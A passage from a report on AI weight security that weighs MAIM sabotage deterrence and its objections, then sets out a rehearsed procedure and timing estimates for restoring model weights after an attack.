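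Hidden copies of the weights are a problem for MAIM, because a state could destroy every large data centre in a rival country and still miss a tape in a vault. At 4 bits per weight, the example model fits on one server with eight accelerators, so a surviving copy could still be used on a small scale. But MAIM is meant to stop projects to build more capable models, and those need a great many accelerators, which are much harder to hide than a file. Hidden copies therefore weaken the argument for MAIM most when the dangerous model already exists.

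Even if an attacker destroyed every copy of the weights, the developer could retrain the model. It would still have its staff and their know-how, and better methods make it cheaper to reach the same level later. Sabotage would therefore only delay the developer, and the attacker may have to strike again. Defenders of MAIM can reply that a standing threat of sabotage can deter the second attempt at training as well as the first, which is plausible if rivals can see the second attempt coming.

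Longterm Wiki's *MAIM (Mutually Assured AI Malfunction)* lists objections to deterrence by sabotage from RAND, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They question whether states can observe one another's progress, what would trigger an attack, and whether attacks would escalate. Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, a training run that is about to become dangerous may look like any other, so a state could start a war by attacking a harmless project.

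Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a lasting advantage. In their view, the race itself creates the danger of escalation, and the right stabilising measures could turn the urge to sabotage into deterrence. Supporters also see MAIM as a starting point for international agreements and ways to verify them. The reply is convincing about why states would consider sabotage, but weaker on escalation, because states may still misjudge when to carry it out.

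Whether or not MAIM works, an attacker who only wants delay can succeed without destroying any backups, by wrecking the machines or quietly spoiling a training run. Spoiling a run carries less risk of retaliation, so integrity checks are at least as important against states as guards and hardened buildings. If MAIM does work, a developer that makes its project impossible to sabotage weakens the deterrent, and rivals may attack sooner. Backing up the weights probably has little effect on this, because rivals can still attack the accelerators.

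### Restoring the model

After any of these attacks, staff will be under pressure to get the model running again. FAI notes that the cost of idle computing complicates decisions about containing an attack and recovering from it. If a $3 billion hall lasts five years, each idle day costs about $1.6 million. An agreed procedure makes it easier to resist shortcuts:

1. Staff disconnect the affected machines and stop all scheduled deletions and backups, so that nothing overwrites a good copy.
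2. They build clean servers from signed software and replace every account that the attacker might have used.
3. An administrator who doesn't run the live systems chooses the newest backup from before the attack began.
4. Enough key custodians meet to rebuild the key. They use it on a clean machine.
5. Staff make a working copy and put the original backup away again, still unalterable.
6. They compare every shard's hash with the signed list, which the owner keeps apart from both the live systems and the backups.
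7. They load the weights, ask a fixed set of questions, including open ones, and compare the answers with the recorded results.
8. They replace any backup that the attack destroyed before returning the model to service.

Moving the data is a small part of the work. At 10 Gbit/s, 2 TB arrives in about 27 minutes. The other times in this table are invented, apart from the hashing, but the proportions are realistic for an attack that left the building standing:

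| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Bring three key custodians together | 4 hours |
| Build and check a clean group of servers | 12 hours |
| Copy the weights at 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes |
| Check the hashes at 1 GB/s | 33 minutes |
| Load and test the model | 2 hours |

Copying takes about 2 per cent of the 19 hours, so a faster link would hardly help. If the machines are gone, restoring the model could take far longer. AWS was still replacing its damaged equipment in the Emirates more than six months after the strikes. An owner who needs the model back quickly should have an agreement for accelerators in another region, at the same security level as the ones they replace.

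A 1 Mbit/s limit on data leaving the backup site would stretch those 27 minutes to 185 days. The owner can plan to send an encrypted drive by courier, or let two people open a faster link for one transfer. Either is fine if staff have practised it and know before an emergency who can change the limit.

Rehearsals are the only good evidence that the restoration procedure works. The team should restore the real backup onto clean machines, inside a protected area, and time each step. The system's designer should stay out of the room, because in a real recovery that person may be unavailable or may be the saboteur. Between full rehearsals, the custodians can practise by rebuilding a test key.

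If a company rehearses restoring its weights four times a year and succeeds every time for three years, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With two backups, each with that failure rate and sharing no administrator, key or region, the chance that both fail would be at most about 5 per cent.
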